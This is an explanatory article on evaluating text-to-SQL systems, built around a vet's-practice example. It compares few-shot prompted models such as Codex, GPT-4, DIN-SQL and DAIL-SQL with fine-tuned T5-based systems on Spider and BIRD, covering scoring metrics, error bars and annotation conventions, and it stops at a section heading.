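# Comparing few-shot language models with fine-tuned systems on text-to-SQL benchmarks

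## How text-to-SQL systems are built and scored

Text-to-SQL is the task of turning a question in ordinary language into a query in SQL, the standard database language. Companies and public bodies keep much of their data in relational databases, which are sets of linked tables. Text-to-SQL programs let people who cannot write SQL query this data without asking a colleague who can. Researchers have worked on such programs for decades, first with handwritten rules, then with neural networks trained for the task, and since about 2022 increasingly with large language models. *Text-to-SQL Evaluation Toolkit* (Hassanzadeh, Perlitz and colleagues, 2026) reports that the best systems now come close to human accuracy on some test collections.

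To turn questions into SQL, a developer can either give a general language model the question with some instructions or train a model further on thousands of questions paired with queries. Researchers have disagreed since 2022 about which works better. Published scores settle this less often than they seem to, because teams rarely test their systems under the same conditions.

### A small example

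Suppose a vet's practice keeps two tables. The first lists the owners:

| owner_id | name | town |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Amara | Leith |
| 2 | Tomasz | Perth |
| 3 | Ines | Leith |

The other, `pet`, lists the animals, and its last column refers back to `owner`:

| pet_id | name | age | owner_id |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Biscuit | 7 | 1 |
| 2 | Moth | 3 | 1 |
| 3 | Juno | 9 | 2 |
| 4 | Pickle | 12 | 3 |

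The list of a database's tables, their columns and the links between them is its schema. A receptionist asks: "What are the names of the pets aged 5 or over whose owners live in Leith?" An annotator who prepares this question for a benchmark writes down a correct SQL query, the gold query:

```
SELECT pet.name
FROM pet JOIN owner ON pet.owner_id = owner.owner_id
WHERE owner.town = 'Leith' AND pet.age >= 5
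```

The query returns Biscuit and Pickle. A text-to-SQL system gets the question and the schema, and has to write an equivalent query. It must find the right columns, join the tables on the right link, and read "5 or over" as including 5. This is easy with seven columns but harder in enterprise databases, which can have a thousand.

### Prompting and fine-tuning

A prompted model is a language model used without further training. Its input, the prompt, contains instructions, the schema and the question, and may also include worked examples, each a question with its query. Each example is called a shot, so a zero-shot prompt has none and a few-shot prompt has several. A one-shot prompt for the vet's practice might list the columns of both tables, give the example "How many owners live in Perth?" with the query that counts them, and end with the receptionist's question.

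Prompting can need very little labelled data, since a developer can write three or four examples in an afternoon. But some prompted systems look up the most similar solved questions for each new one, so they need a large pool to search, often the benchmark's whole training set. For these systems, "few-shot" refers to the number of examples in each prompt, not the amount of labelled data the system draws on.

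A fine-tuned system starts from a base model, a language model not yet trained for text-to-SQL. Engineers train it on thousands of questions with their schemas and gold queries, adjusting its weights (the numbers that determine its output) to make the gold query a more probable answer. Li, Luo and colleagues (2024) write in *The Dawn of Natural Language to SQL* that the practical difference is access, since prompts work with any model while fine-tuning needs one with open weights. This is nearly right, though some companies also sell fine-tuning of their closed models.

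Fine-tuning and prompting also differ in when they use computation. Fine-tuning takes a lot of computation before the first question arrives. Afterwards, a model with a few billion parameters often needs only a short prompt, so each answer takes little computation. Prompting requires no training in advance, but developers have usually paired it with much larger models and longer prompts, both of which add computation to every question.

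Developers of both prompted and fine-tuned systems can choose how much computation to use on each question. Greedy decoding uses the least, producing one answer by always taking the model's most probable next token (a word or piece of a word). Self-consistency uses more because the system samples many queries, runs them all, and returns one whose execution result is the most common. A pipeline makes several model calls, for instance one to choose tables, one to write the query and one to repair it. DIN-SQL, a prompted system from 2023, breaks the question into parts and then has GPT-4 correct its own draft. CodeS, which was fine-tuned from an open code model, produces several candidate queries and runs them on the database to select one. Two systems therefore seldom differ only in whether they are prompted or fine-tuned, and some are both, since developers can include few-shot examples in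 a fine-tuned model's prompt.

### Three benchmarks

*Spider* (Yu, Zhang and colleagues, 2018) is the oldest of the three main benchmarks. Eleven students at Yale spent about 1,000 hours writing 10,181 questions and 5,693 distinct queries for 200 databases in 138 subject areas. The training set has 8,659 questions, of which 1,659 come from six older collections. The development set, which is public and which teams use while they build a system, has 1,034 questions, and the test set, which is used for the final score, has 2,147. The training questions cover 146 databases, the development questions 20 and the test questions 40, and no database appears in more than one set. TypeSQL, a system of the time, got 8.2% of the test queries right under this rule, compared with 33.0% when Yu and colleagues let questions about the same database appear in both training and test data. Spider is easier in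 other ways, because the students avoided vague questions and those that need outside knowledge, and they spelled out abbreviated column names.

Real databases are messier, and *Can LLM Already Serve as A Database Interface?* (Li, Hui and colleagues, 2023) introduced BIRD to reflect that. It has 12,751 question-query pairs on 95 databases, which average 549,000 rows each, compared with 2,000 in Spider. Values are often left untidy, such as salaries stored as text with a currency sign. Like Spider, BIRD uses different databases for each split, with 69 for training, 11 for development (1,534 questions) and 15 for a hidden test set (1,789 questions). Many questions come with a hint, which the benchmark calls external knowledge. In one example on the benchmark's site, BIRD's *A Big Bench for Large-Scale Database Grounded Text-to-SQLs*, the hint explains that a loan requires an account of the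 type "owner", which a model could hardly guess from the question. The leaderboard there has a column for these hints, labeled "oracle knowledge", because they affect accuracy so much. On the test set, they raised the accuracy of GPT-4, the strongest model in the 2023 paper, by 20.0 percentage points, and that of human database specialists by 20.6 points, to 92.96%.

*Spider 2.0* (Lei, Chen et al., 2024) tests systems on the kind of database that large companies run. The original benchmark had 632 tasks on 213 databases, and systems work as agents that explore a project's files, run commands and write several queries before answering. In two simpler versions, Lite and Snow, which have 547 tasks each, each task requires a single SQL query. Lite's databases run on several products with different SQL dialects, while Snow's all run on Snowflake. Databases in both versions average about 800 columns,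 compared with 54 in BIRD and 27 in Spider, and gold queries are about 150 tokens long, compared with fewer than 20 in Spider.

Spider 2.0 has no training or development set, so the rule that test databases must not appear in training holds trivially for its own data. Teams that want to fine-tune have to find question-query pairs elsewhere, and Lei and colleagues had to choose the examples for their few-shot prompts by hand. Contamination, the presence of benchmark questions or answers in a model's training data, is a separate risk. The gold queries began as public tutorials and forum posts, which a base model may well have been trained on, so the annotators rewrote them, changing parameters or answer formats in 84.2% of the examples and the meaning of the question in 42%. This protection weakened when XLANG Lab, the research group behind the benchmark, released all examples and gold answers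 in December 2024, though only a small part of the gold SQL. In May 2025 the maintainers also replaced the original agent setting with a set of 68 tasks, Spider2-DBT, so a score "on Spider 2.0" can refer to any of four sets of tasks.

### Exact match, execution accuracy and test-suite accuracy

Ideally, a predicted query would be scored as correct if it returned the same result as the gold query on every possible database. No program can decide this for all pairs of queries, so benchmarks use approximations.

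Exact match (EM) compares the text of the predicted query with that of the reference query. Spider's scoring script splits each query into its clauses (SELECT, WHERE and so on) and treats each clause as a set, so the order of the columns after SELECT doesn't matter. A prediction counts as correct if every clause matches, and EM is the share of predictions counted as correct. Spider's version ignores the values in conditions, such as 'Leith' or 5.

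Execution accuracy (EX) compares results instead. The scorer runs both queries on the benchmark's database and counts the prediction as correct if the two results are the same. With Vₙ for the result of the gold query on question n, V̂ₙ for the result of the prediction, and N questions in all,

EX = (1/N) · Σₙ 1(Vₙ = V̂ₙ),

where 1(·) is 1 if the equality holds and 0 if it does not.

Each measure goes wrong in its own way, as three predictions for the receptionist's question show. One system writes a nested query in place of the join:

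```
SELECT name FROM pet
WHERE age >= 5 AND owner_id IN
  (SELECT owner_id FROM owner WHERE town = 'Leith')
```

This query is correct whatever the tables contain, as long as each owner has a distinct `owner_id`. It still fails exact match because its FROM and WHERE clauses differ from those of the gold query. Another system copies the gold query but writes `pet.age > 5`, which wrongly leaves out five-year-olds. The practice has no five-year-old pets, so the query returns Biscuit and Pickle and passes on execution. If a system's only mistake is writing 'Perth' instead of 'Leith', its query returns Juno, but Spider's exact match still accepts it.

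If we add a row to `pet` for Olive, aged 5, who belongs to Ines, the gold query returns Biscuit, Pickle and Olive. The query with `> 5` still returns only Biscuit and Pickle, so comparing the results now reveals the error.

| Prediction | Correct? | Exact match | Execution, original rows | Execution, with Olive |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nested query for the join | yes | fails | passes | passes |
| `> 5` for `>= 5` | no | fails | passes | fails |
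| 'Perth' for 'Leith' | no | passes | fails | fails |

Test-suite accuracy (TS) systematically adds test data that, like Olive's row, exposes wrong queries. *Semantic Evaluation for Text-to-SQL with Distilled Test Suites* (Zhong, Yu and Klein, 2020) requires a prediction to return the same result as the gold query on several databases, built to expose queries that match only by chance. The method makes small changes to the gold query, one at a time, such as changing a comparison sign, raising or lowering a number by one, or dropping a condition. On Spider this gives an average of 94 altered queries per gold query. The method then repeatedly fills the schema with random data and keeps a database only if the gold query returns a different result from an altered version that no earlier database had caught. In the vet's practice, the original rows already catch a query that drops the condition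 on the town, because Juno then appears in the result. They do not catch `>= 6`, but adding Olive does. To catch `>= 4`, the suite would need a four-year-old pet in Leith.

When tested on a single database, 5% of the altered queries passed on Spider's development set, and the search over 1,000 random databases per schema brought this below 1%. The 5% does not estimate how many real predictions pass by luck, because models do not make mistakes in the same proportions as a program that edits queries at random. Zhong and colleagues also checked 100 real predictions on which their method and exact match disagreed, and their method was right every time. Across 21 systems, exact match wrongly rejected 2.5% of predictions on average and 8.1% in the worst case.

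A prediction that passes on the whole suite also passes on every database in it, so if the suite includes the benchmark's own database, TS cannot be higher than EX. If the gold queries are right, correct predictions pass both tests, so both scores are upper limits on the share of correct predictions, and TS is the tighter limit. Test-suite accuracy became the official *Spider* metric in November 2020, according to the changelog of the repository by Yu, Zhang and colleagues (2018). Many papers kept reporting the older measures, and Yale's leaderboard page, *Spider 1.0*, has separate rankings for execution and exact match.

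Two different queries can also return the same result because the test database has no missing values. *ParSEval* (Chen, Miao and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of a question about the number of schools in a Californian county. The gold query counts school names and the prediction counts school codes. SQL leaves missing values out of a count, so the results differ when a row has a code but no name. With three rows, one of them without a name, the gold query returns 2 and the prediction returns 3.

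Hassanzadeh and colleagues found that scripts for scoring "execution accuracy" differ in how they treat row order, extra columns and empty results. BIRD compares results as sets, so repeated rows make no difference. For example, the receptionist might want the names of owners with a pet aged 5 or over. Once Olive has joined Pickle, a plain join lists Ines twice, while a query that removes duplicates lists her once. BIRD would count these results as equal, but a row-by-row comparison would not. Spider 2.0 compares only the columns that its annotators considered essential, because many questions do not specify which columns to return. A prediction with one extra column would pass under that rule but fail under BIRD's.

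### The uncertainty of one score

A benchmark contains some of the questions that people might ask, and another selection would have given a somewhat different score. Miller (2024), in *Adding Error Bars to Evals*, treats the questions as a random draw from an unlimited supply. If a system answers a share p of n questions correctly, the standard error of that share is

√(p(1 − p)/n).

A score of 70% on Spider's development set, which has 1,034 questions, has a standard error of √(0.7 × 0.3 / 1,034) = 0.0143, or about 1.4 percentage points. On BIRD's development set, which has 1,534 questions, the standard error at 70% is about 1.2 points. A 95% confidence interval extends 1.96 standard errors to either side of the score, so it runs from roughly 67.2% to 72.8% on Spider and from 67.7% to 72.3% on BIRD. BIRD's maintainers also offer Mini-Dev, a set of 500 questions on which the standard error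 at 70% is 2.0 points.

These figures are too small because the formula assumes the questions are independent. Spider's 1,034 development questions cover only 20 databases, about 52 questions each, and BIRD's 1,534 cover 11, about 139 each. A system that misreads a badly named column may miss every question that needs it, so a different choice of databases could have changed the score substantially. In the extreme case, where a system gets either all or none of the questions on each database right, Spider's development set would amount to 20 observations, and the standard error at 70% would be about 10 points.

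The true error is probably somewhere in between. Miller corrects the simple formula with a clustered standard error, which adds a term for each pair of questions in the same group. On three language benchmarks with grouped questions, the clustered error was 1.1, 1.9 and 3.05 times the simple one. None was a text-to-SQL benchmark, so the factor for Spider or BIRD could be different, and an estimate from 11 databases would itself be rough. It seems safest to treat 1.4 and 1.2 points as minimum values.

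### What can differ between two scores

Chance aside, two scores on the same benchmark can differ for any of these reasons:

- The base model. The systems that BIRD's creators tested in 2023 ran from a fine-tuned T5 with 220 million parameters to a prompted GPT-4, so the way of using the model and the model itself changed together.
- The labelled data. One team may train on the benchmark's own training set, another may add pairs from other collections or have a model invent them, and a third may use none.
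- The prompt. It can contain the whole schema or a selection, with or without sample values from the tables, and on BIRD with or without the external knowledge.
- The shots, meaning both their number and their choice. DIN-SQL uses a fixed set that its developers picked by hand, while DAIL-SQL, another prompted GPT-4 system, searches for similar examples.
- The computation per question, from one greedy answer to a pipeline with dozens of samples.
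- The version of the data. Spider's maintainers changed about 4% of the development examples in June 2020. After BIRD released a cleaned development set in September 2023, GPT-4's score rose from 46.35% to 49.15% with the same model, and errors in the gold queries remain.
- The metric, which can decide the winner: Li, Luo and colleagues found that fine-tuned large models led on EX and smaller, older kinds of fine-tuned model on EM.

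## Codex against fine-tuned T5, 2022

In early 2022 the best published result on Spider came from a fine-tuned version of T5, an open language model from Google. Rajkumar, Li and Bahdanau (2022), in *Evaluating the Text-to-SQL Capabilities of Large Language Models*, tested whether a model could match it without being trained for text-to-SQL. Their main candidate was Codex, which OpenAI had made by training its general language model GPT-3 further on code from GitHub. They tested it zero-shot, with greedy decoding, on Spider's development set.

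| System | Use | Valid SQL (%) | EX (%) | TS (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| T5-3B with PICARD | fine-tuned | 97.8 | 79.1 | 71.7 |
| T5-3B | fine-tuned | 88.2 | 74.4 | 68.3 |
| BRIDGE v2 | fine-tuned | not given | 68.0 | not given |
| Codex davinci | zero-shot | 91.6 | 67.0 | 55.1 |
| Codex cushman | zero-shot | 86.3 | 63.7 | 53.0 |
| GPT-3 davinci | zero-shot | 65.0 | 26.3 | 21.7 |

Codex davinci finished one point behind BRIDGE v2, a fine-tuned system from December 2020. Each of those scores has a standard error of about 1.5 points, so this is effectively a tie. T5-3B with PICARD, which has 3 billion parameters, is well ahead of Codex, by 12.1 points on EX and 16.6 on TS. (The paper's text puts Codex's TS at 56.5, but its tables have 55.1. Its breakdown of Codex's answers adds up to 100% only with 55.1, so 56.5 is probably a slip.)

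PICARD (Scholak, Schucher and Bahdanau, 2021) checks a model's SQL query as the model writes it. At each step, it takes the model's most probable next tokens and rejects any that cannot lead to valid SQL for the given schema, such as the name of a column that the table lacks.

Codex was run without PICARD, which checks T5-3B's output as it is generated. About 8.4% of Codex's queries were invalid, mostly because a column did not exist or could have belonged to more than one table, and PICARD is designed to catch both mistakes. Without PICARD, T5-3B leads Codex by 7.4 points on EX and 13.2 on TS. PICARD therefore accounts for more than a third of the EX gap between T5-3B with PICARD and Codex, and that gap would presumably have been smaller if Codex had used the same check.

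The gap is wider on TS because Codex loses 11.9 points between the two measures, while T5-3B with PICARD loses 7.4. Some of Codex's loss comes from what Rajkumar and colleagues call shortcuts. For a question about how many car models the American Motor Company makes, Codex wrote a query that counted the models whose maker has the number 1 and left out the company's name. In the vet's practice, the equivalent would be `owner_id IN (1, 3)` instead of `town = 'Leith'`. That returns Biscuit and Pickle from the original rows, but it fails on any database where other owners live in Leith. Based on a sample of rejected queries, an estimated 5.1% of all Codex's predictions were shortcuts, so they could explain up to 5.1 of the 11.9 points.

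### The effect of the prompt

Rajkumar and colleagues tried eleven prompts on Codex davinci. The best one contained, for each table, the SQL statement that would create it and its first three rows. For the receptionist's question it would look roughly like this:

```
CREATE TABLE owner (
  owner_id int primary key, name text, town text)
/* First three rows:
1  Amara   Leith
2  Tomasz  Perth
3  Ines    Leith */

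CREATE TABLE pet (
  pet_id int primary key, name text, age int, owner_id int,
  foreign key (owner_id) references owner(owner_id))
/* First three rows:
1  Biscuit  7  1
2  Moth     3  1
3  Juno     9  2 */

-- Answer in SQLite, using these tables.
-- What are the names of the pets aged 5 or over
-- whose owners live in Leith?
SELECT
```

The other prompts left out parts of this or changed the number of rows, and the scores moved a great deal:

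| Contents of the prompt besides the question | EX (%) | TS (%) |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing about the database | 8.3 | 8.2 |
| Names of tables and columns | 56.8 | 47.5 |
| CREATE TABLE statements | 59.9 | 50.0 |
| CREATE TABLE statements, 1 row per table | 64.8 | 53.7 |
| CREATE TABLE statements, 3 rows per table | 67.0 | 55.1 |
| CREATE TABLE statements, 5 rows per table | 65.3 | 53.9 |
| CREATE TABLE statements, 10 rows per table | 63.3 | 52.4 |

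With the question alone, Codex has to guess the table and column names, and only 14% of its queries ran. Listing the names accounts for most of the improvement. The CREATE TABLE statements add the columns' types and the links between tables, which raises EX by another 3.1 points. Three sample rows then add 7.1 points, presumably because they show how values are written in the database, for instance whether the town column contains "Leith" or "Leith, Edinburgh". The same rows add only 5.1 points on TS. EX may rise more because the rows also make shortcuts easier, for instance by showing that owners 1 and 3 live in Leith.

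Excluding the prompt with no schema, Codex's EX varies by 10.2 points across prompts, nearly as much as the gap between Codex and T5-3B with PICARD. The 67.0 in the main table is the best of the eleven results, chosen using the same questions that produced the score, so it is probably slightly too high. Rajkumar and colleagues did not check it on Spider's hidden test set because that would have meant sending the hidden questions to OpenAI, which might then have trained on them. On the test set, the fine-tuned systems T5-3B with PICARD and BRIDGE v2 score 75.1 and 64.3 EX, both lower than their development scores.

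The benefit of sample rows depended on the version of Codex. Chang and Fosler-Lussier (2023), in *How to Prompt LLMs for Text-to-SQL*, ran a similar experiment on a later version, code-davinci-002. It scored 71.8 EX with CREATE TABLE statements alone and 73.3 with three rows per table, a gain of 1.5 points compared with 7.1 in the earlier experiment. Their best prompt, which put the schema in lower case and listed three different values for each column instead of three whole rows, scored 75.7. *ACT-SQL* (2023) also found sample rows useful with GPT-3.5-turbo, a later OpenAI model, which scored lowest without them but showed no further improvement with a large number of rows.

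A paper could therefore correctly report either 67 or 75 for "Codex, zero-shot, on Spider". Chang and Fosler-Lussier similarly complain that papers proposing a new prompting method often also describe the database differently. GPT-4 soon overtook the original figure too. *Semantic Decomposition of Question and SQL for Text-to-SQL Parsing* (2023) reports about 74% EX for the May 2023 version under what it describes as the same zero-shot conditions.

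### What the main table does not hold fixed

The Codex and T5 rows differ in more than fine-tuning:

- Rajkumar and colleagues ran Codex and GPT-3 themselves but copied the T5 and BRIDGE scores from earlier papers. The copy is slightly off for T5-3B with PICARD, which has 79.3 EX and 71.9 TS in the paper by Scholak and colleagues.
- Some rows in the full table use database content and others only the schema. This matters for the fine-tuned models as well, since T5-3B with PICARD drops from 79.3 to 76.3 EX without it.
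- The systems that do use content get it in different forms. T5 and BRIDGE receive values that match words in the question, so their input for the vet's practice would mark "Leith" next to the column `town`. Codex receives the first three rows of each table, whatever the question is.
- OpenAI did not publish the size of Codex. Rajkumar and colleagues guess that Codex davinci is as large as GPT-3 davinci, for which an outside estimate is 175 billion parameters, and they warn readers not to rely on this. If the guess is right, Codex is almost sixty times the size of T5-3B.
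- T5 trained on 7,000 Spider examples and Codex on none, although Spider's development set is on GitHub, so Codex may have trained on that.
- T5 kept the four most promising partial queries as it wrote, and BRIDGE kept 64. Codex wrote one.

In *Bridging Textual and Tabular Data for Cross-Domain Text-to-SQL Semantic Parsing* (2020), which introduced BRIDGE, Lin, Socher and Xiong warned in a footnote against reading leaderboard differences as differences between methods, because every team processes the data in its own way before and after the model runs. The 68.0 in the comparison with Codex is the score of a single BRIDGE model, while three BRIDGE models combined scored 70.3.

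It is hard to say which system these differences favor overall. Codex was probably far larger, and its prompt was chosen for this evaluation, but T5 had Spider's training examples and PICARD. The table supports the modest conclusion that in 2022 a general code model with no Spider training could do about as well as the best fine-tuned system of fifteen months earlier, but it doesn't measure how much fine-tuning helps.

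### Two better-controlled comparisons

The same paper contains two smaller experiments that come closer to answering that.

In one comparison, Rajkumar and colleagues tested Codex and T5-3B on GeoQuery, a set of questions about American geography, and Scholar, a set about academic publications. Each set has a single database. Both models received the same worked examples, Codex in its prompt and T5 as training data. The number of examples ranged from zero to 40 on GeoQuery, but only ten fitted into Codex's prompt on Scholar because its queries and schema are longer.

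On GeoQuery, Codex davinci beat T5 with no examples and was still well ahead with 40. On Scholar, T5 won with no examples, but Codex led with five and ten. So when labelled data was very scarce, it was more useful in Codex's prompt than for fine-tuning T5. This advantage may not last as the data grows. T5 reached 85.7% TS when trained on all 549 GeoQuery examples and 87.2% when trained on all 499 Scholar examples. Codex could not have fit that many examples in its prompt.

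Even with the same examples, the two systems had different base models, and T5 had already been trained on Spider before GeoQuery or Scholar. Rajkumar and colleagues also chose T5's learning rate using a validation set, which is extra labelled data that Codex did not require. The Spider training may even have reduced T5's accuracy, because GeoQuery's annotators wrote some kinds of query differently from Spider's.

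The other experiment fixes the base model. OpenAI sold fine-tuning for some sizes of GPT-3, and Rajkumar and colleagues trained three of them on Spider's full training set. These scores all come from the prompt with CREATE TABLE statements and no rows:

| Base model | Prompted, EX (%) | Fine-tuned, EX (%) |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-3 ada | 2.3 | 20.2 |
| GPT-3 babbage | 5.7 | 34.8 |
| GPT-3 curie | 12.6 | 51.3 |
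| GPT-3 davinci | 26.3 | not tested |
| Codex cushman | 62.1 | not tested |
| Codex davinci | 59.9 | not tested |

Fine-tuning raised curie from 12.6 to 51.3 EX, and from 8.3 to 46.9 TS. This is the paper's clearest evidence of fine-tuning's effect, since the model, prompt and questions stayed the same. The share of valid queries fell slightly, from 70.9% to 66.9%, so the gain did not come from better syntax. Rajkumar and colleagues call these results preliminary. They used OpenAI's default settings and did not look for better ones because of the cost, so careful tuning might have raised curie's scores further.

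Fine-tuned curie also scored almost twice as high as prompted GPT-3 davinci, a model that may be 26 times larger. Yet it was 10.8 points behind Codex cushman, which had no Spider training and which Rajkumar and colleagues guess to be about curie's size. If they are right about the size, OpenAI's training on code improved text-to-SQL performance more than thousands of Spider examples did. Whether fine-tuning appears to beat prompting therefore depends on which models are compared.

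The paper names fine-tuning Codex as a next step but reports no result for it. This can no longer be done with the models tested here. OpenAI shut down the Codex models on 23 March 2023, and the GPT-3 models, along with customers' fine-tuned versions, on 4 January 2024, according to its *Deprecations* page. AI Snake Oil's *OpenAI's policies hinder reproducible research on language models* counted about a hundred papers that had used Codex, and noted that OpenAI gave three days' notice of the shutdown. OpenAI then offered researchers access for a limited time. The T5 results are easier to repeat because the model and PICARD's code are public.

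### The penalty for not knowing the annotators' conventions

A question can have several reasonable answers even though the benchmark accepts only one. For example, a request for the name of the youngest pet doesn't specify how to handle ties. One annotator might sort the pets by age and keep the first (`ORDER BY age LIMIT 1`), while another might select every pet whose age equals the minimum. Both queries return the same name when there is a single youngest pet, but if two pets tie, the first query returns one name and the second returns both.

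When a question asks for the largest or smallest item, Spider's annotators usually wrote a query that returns one row, even if several items tie. A model fine-tuned on thousands of their queries learns this convention and others, such as whether to return a name or an identifying number and whether to include the column used for sorting. A zero-shot model sees no examples of these conventions, so it can write a query that any user would accept and still be marked wrong. Test-suite accuracy can make this worse because it also runs queries on random databases, which are more likely to contain ties than the original database.

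Rajkumar and colleagues tried to measure how often the test suite rejected acceptable queries. A human annotator judged a random sample of 100 Codex queries that ran but failed the test suite, and found 31 acceptable. Of these 31, eight returned extra columns. For example, when one question asked for conductors' names in order of their years of work, Codex listed the years as well. Another five used a different column from the one Spider's annotators would have used, four handled ties differently, and fourteen were acceptable for other reasons.

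The 31% corresponds to 11.3% of all Codex's predictions. Counting these as correct would raise its TS from 55.1 to about 66.4 and narrow its gap behind T5-3B with PICARD from 16.6 points to 5.3. That would be too generous to Codex, because nobody checked T5's rejected queries in the same way, and some of those must have been acceptable too. The sample is also only 100 queries, so the 95% interval for the 31% runs from about 22% to 40%, and the correction could be anywhere between 8 and 15 points. Some of the judgements are also debatable. For example, one question asks for Asian countries with a larger population than "any country in Africa", and the annotator accepted Codex's reading of "any" as "every".

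Examples in the prompt can supply some of the missing conventions. In one GeoQuery case from the paper's appendix, Codex was asked for the population of the largest state and at first returned the state's name too. With ten examples in the prompt, it returned only the population. In another case, it changed how it looked for a minimum to match GeoQuery's annotators and copied their unusual practice of naming tables `STATEalias0`. Rajkumar and colleagues picked these cases by hand, so the cases show that this can happen but not how often.

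The penalty would be even larger for exact match, so Rajkumar and colleagues left that measure out, as did *A comprehensive evaluation of ChatGPT's zero-shot Text-to-SQL capability* (2023).

In *Evaluating Cross-Domain Text-to-SQL Models and Benchmarks*, Pourreza and Rafiei (2023) rewrote 206 of the 1,034 gold queries in Spider's development set, mostly to return every tied row, and then scored the revised set as if a system had produced it. Its execution accuracy was 92.3%. A system that interpreted every question correctly but followed the rewritten queries' conventions for ties and grouping would therefore lose almost eight points.

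A blind evaluation compared a prompted system, DIN-SQL running on GPT-4, with a fine-tuned one, a smaller T5 with PICARD, on the 102 development questions that both had failed. The evaluators accepted 81.6% of DIN-SQL's queries and 25.5% of T5's. They accepted only 67.3% of the gold queries, so DIN-SQL did better than the answer key on these questions. Counting the accepted queries as correct raises DIN-SQL's score on the whole development set by about 8 points and T5's by about 2.5.

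There are reasons to discount this. The two judges, Pourreza and Rafiei, had also built DIN-SQL, and the paper's introduction gives 87% where its results have 81.6%. GPT-4 was also a much stronger model than this T5, which had 67.2 EX before PICARD, so many of T5's rejected queries were actually wrong. But the kinds of mistakes are still informative, because T5 made errors in handling ties, grouping and nested queries in the same proportions as the gold queries did, as one would expect from a model trained on those annotators' work. T5 is marked correct whenever the gold query contains the same mistake.

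## GPT-4 prompting on the Spider leaderboard, 2023

In spring 2023, a prompted system took first place for execution accuracy on Spider's hidden test set. *DIN-SQL* (Pourreza and Rafiei, 2023) reported 85.3% with GPT-4, compared with 79.9% for the best fine-tuned system. By September, DAIL-SQL held the record at 86.6%. *Text-to-SQL Empowered by Large Language Models* (Gao, Wang and colleagues, 2023) introduced this method, which also prompts GPT-4.

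| System | Use | Development set, EX (%) | Test set, EX (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| DAIL-SQL, GPT-4, self-consistency | prompted | 83.6 | 86.6 |
| DAIL-SQL, GPT-4 | prompted | 83.1 | 86.2 |
| DIN-SQL, GPT-4 | prompted | 82.8 | 85.3 |
| C3, ChatGPT | zero-shot | 81.8 | 82.3 |
| RESDSQL-3B with NatSQL | fine-tuned | 84.1 | 79.9 |
| Graphix-3B with PICARD | fine-tuned | 81.0 | 77.6 |
| T5-3B with PICARD | fine-tuned | 79.3 | 75.1 |

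The fine-tuned entries each have about 3 billion parameters. *RESDSQL* (Li, Zhang and colleagues, 2023) gives its model the most relevant tables and columns instead of an unordered schema, and the model writes the query's SQL keywords before the full query. NatSQL is a simplified form of SQL that omits the parts with no clear counterpart in ordinary language, such as GROUP BY. *Graphix-T5* (2023) adds layers to T5 that treat the question and the schema as a graph.

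The test set has 2,147 questions, so each of the top scores has a standard error of 0.7 to 0.9 points by the simple binomial formula. DIN-SQL's 5.4-point lead over RESDSQL is therefore unlikely to be due to chance, but DAIL-SQL's 0.9-point lead over DIN-SQL could well be.

On the development set, however, RESDSQL is ahead of every prompted system. The prompted systems score 0.5 to 3.1 points higher on the test set than on the development set, while the fine-tuned ones score 3.4 to 4.2 points lower. Pourreza and Rafiei suggest that the test set may have fewer ambiguous schemas and fewer questions that require looking at the data. That might explain the gains, but not the fine-tuned systems' losses on the same questions. Perhaps the fine-tuned systems' developers used the development set to choose between versions of a model, which would make their scores on it too high.

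The base model mattered at least as much as the prompting method. DIN-SQL scored 78.2 on the test set with Codex davinci, below RESDSQL, and took first place only with GPT-4. The fine-tuned systems stayed well ahead on exact match, where Graphix scored 74 and DIN-SQL scored 60.

### DIN-SQL

Pourreza and Rafiei began by looking at mistakes. They gave Codex 500 questions from Spider's training set and sorted its failures by hand. The largest group had the wrong tables, columns or values, and the next largest had faulty joins. DIN-SQL splits the task into four steps, each with its own prompt:

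1. The model lists the parts of the schema and the values that the question refers to. For the receptionist's question, these are `pet.name`, `pet.age`, `owner.town`, the link between the two `owner_id` columns, and the values 5 and Leith.
2. The model decides whether the question needs one table, a join, or a nested query or set operation. The receptionist's question needs a join.
3. The model writes the query, using a prompt for that class of question. For one-table questions, the examples are simple question-query pairs. For joins, they include a NatSQL version before the SQL. For nested queries, they also solve the sub-questions first.
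4. The model checks its query for small errors, such as a missing DISTINCT. This prompt has no examples.

The examples are the same for every question. The first step uses ten picked at random from Spider's training set, and the examples for writing queries all come from one training database about a university.

On the development set, GPT-4 scored 64.9 zero-shot, 67.4 with the examples in one ordinary prompt, and 74.2 with DIN-SQL. Most of the gain over zero-shot came from splitting up the task. With Codex, the full system scored 69.9. Removing the first step lowered this to 65.9, and giving every question the one-table prompt lowered it to 63.1. The last step, correction, is sensitive to wording. GPT-4 scored 73.3 without it, 70.0 when told that its query contained bugs, and 74.2 when asked to check for possible problems.

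The 74.2 is far below the 82.8 that Gao and colleagues list for DIN-SQL on the same questions, most likely because the metrics differ. Pourreza and Rafiei give Codex's zero-shot "execution accuracy" as 55.1, which is the test-suite score from Rajkumar and colleagues; its EX was 67.0. Pourreza and Rafiei's own development scores are probably test-suite scores too. One of their tables compares the 55.1 with an EX of 79.3 for T5-3B with PICARD, which makes fine-tuning appear to lead by 24 points when the gap on EX was about 12.

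DIN-SQL was also slow and expensive. Pourreza and Rafiei put the cost at about $0.50 and 60 seconds per question with GPT-4.

### DAIL-SQL

DAIL-SQL picks new examples for each question. It starts by having a model write a draft query, which serves only to find similar examples. It then replaces the words in the question that refer to the database with placeholders:

"What are the ___ of the ___ aged ___ or over whose ___ live in ___?"

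The program does the same to every question in Spider's training set and ranks them by similarity to this one, using a language model that turns sentences into vectors. It also strips table names, column names and values from the draft query and from each training query, then compares what is left using Jaccard similarity, the number of distinct tokens two queries share divided by the number that appear in either. Training questions whose queries score above a threshold (0.9 in most experiments) move to the front of the ranking, and the first few go into the prompt.

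A training question about films could therefore be a good example for the vet's practice. The final prompt would look roughly like this:

```
/* Example questions with their queries */
/* What are the titles of the films lasting 90 minutes
   or over whose directors live in Spain? */
SELECT film.title
FROM film JOIN director
  ON film.director_id = director.director_id
WHERE director.country = 'Spain' AND film.length >= 90

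(more examples)

CREATE TABLE owner (...)
CREATE TABLE pet (...)
/* What are the names of the pets aged 5 or over
   whose owners live in Leith? */
SELECT
```

The examples come without their schemas, which keeps the prompt short.

In most of the development-set experiments, the draft query came from Graphix, a fine-tuned system, so those scores do not reflect prompting alone. For the leaderboard entry, Gao and colleagues had GPT-4 write the draft as well, with examples chosen only by the masked question, so that the system used a single model.

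### Experiments on the prompt

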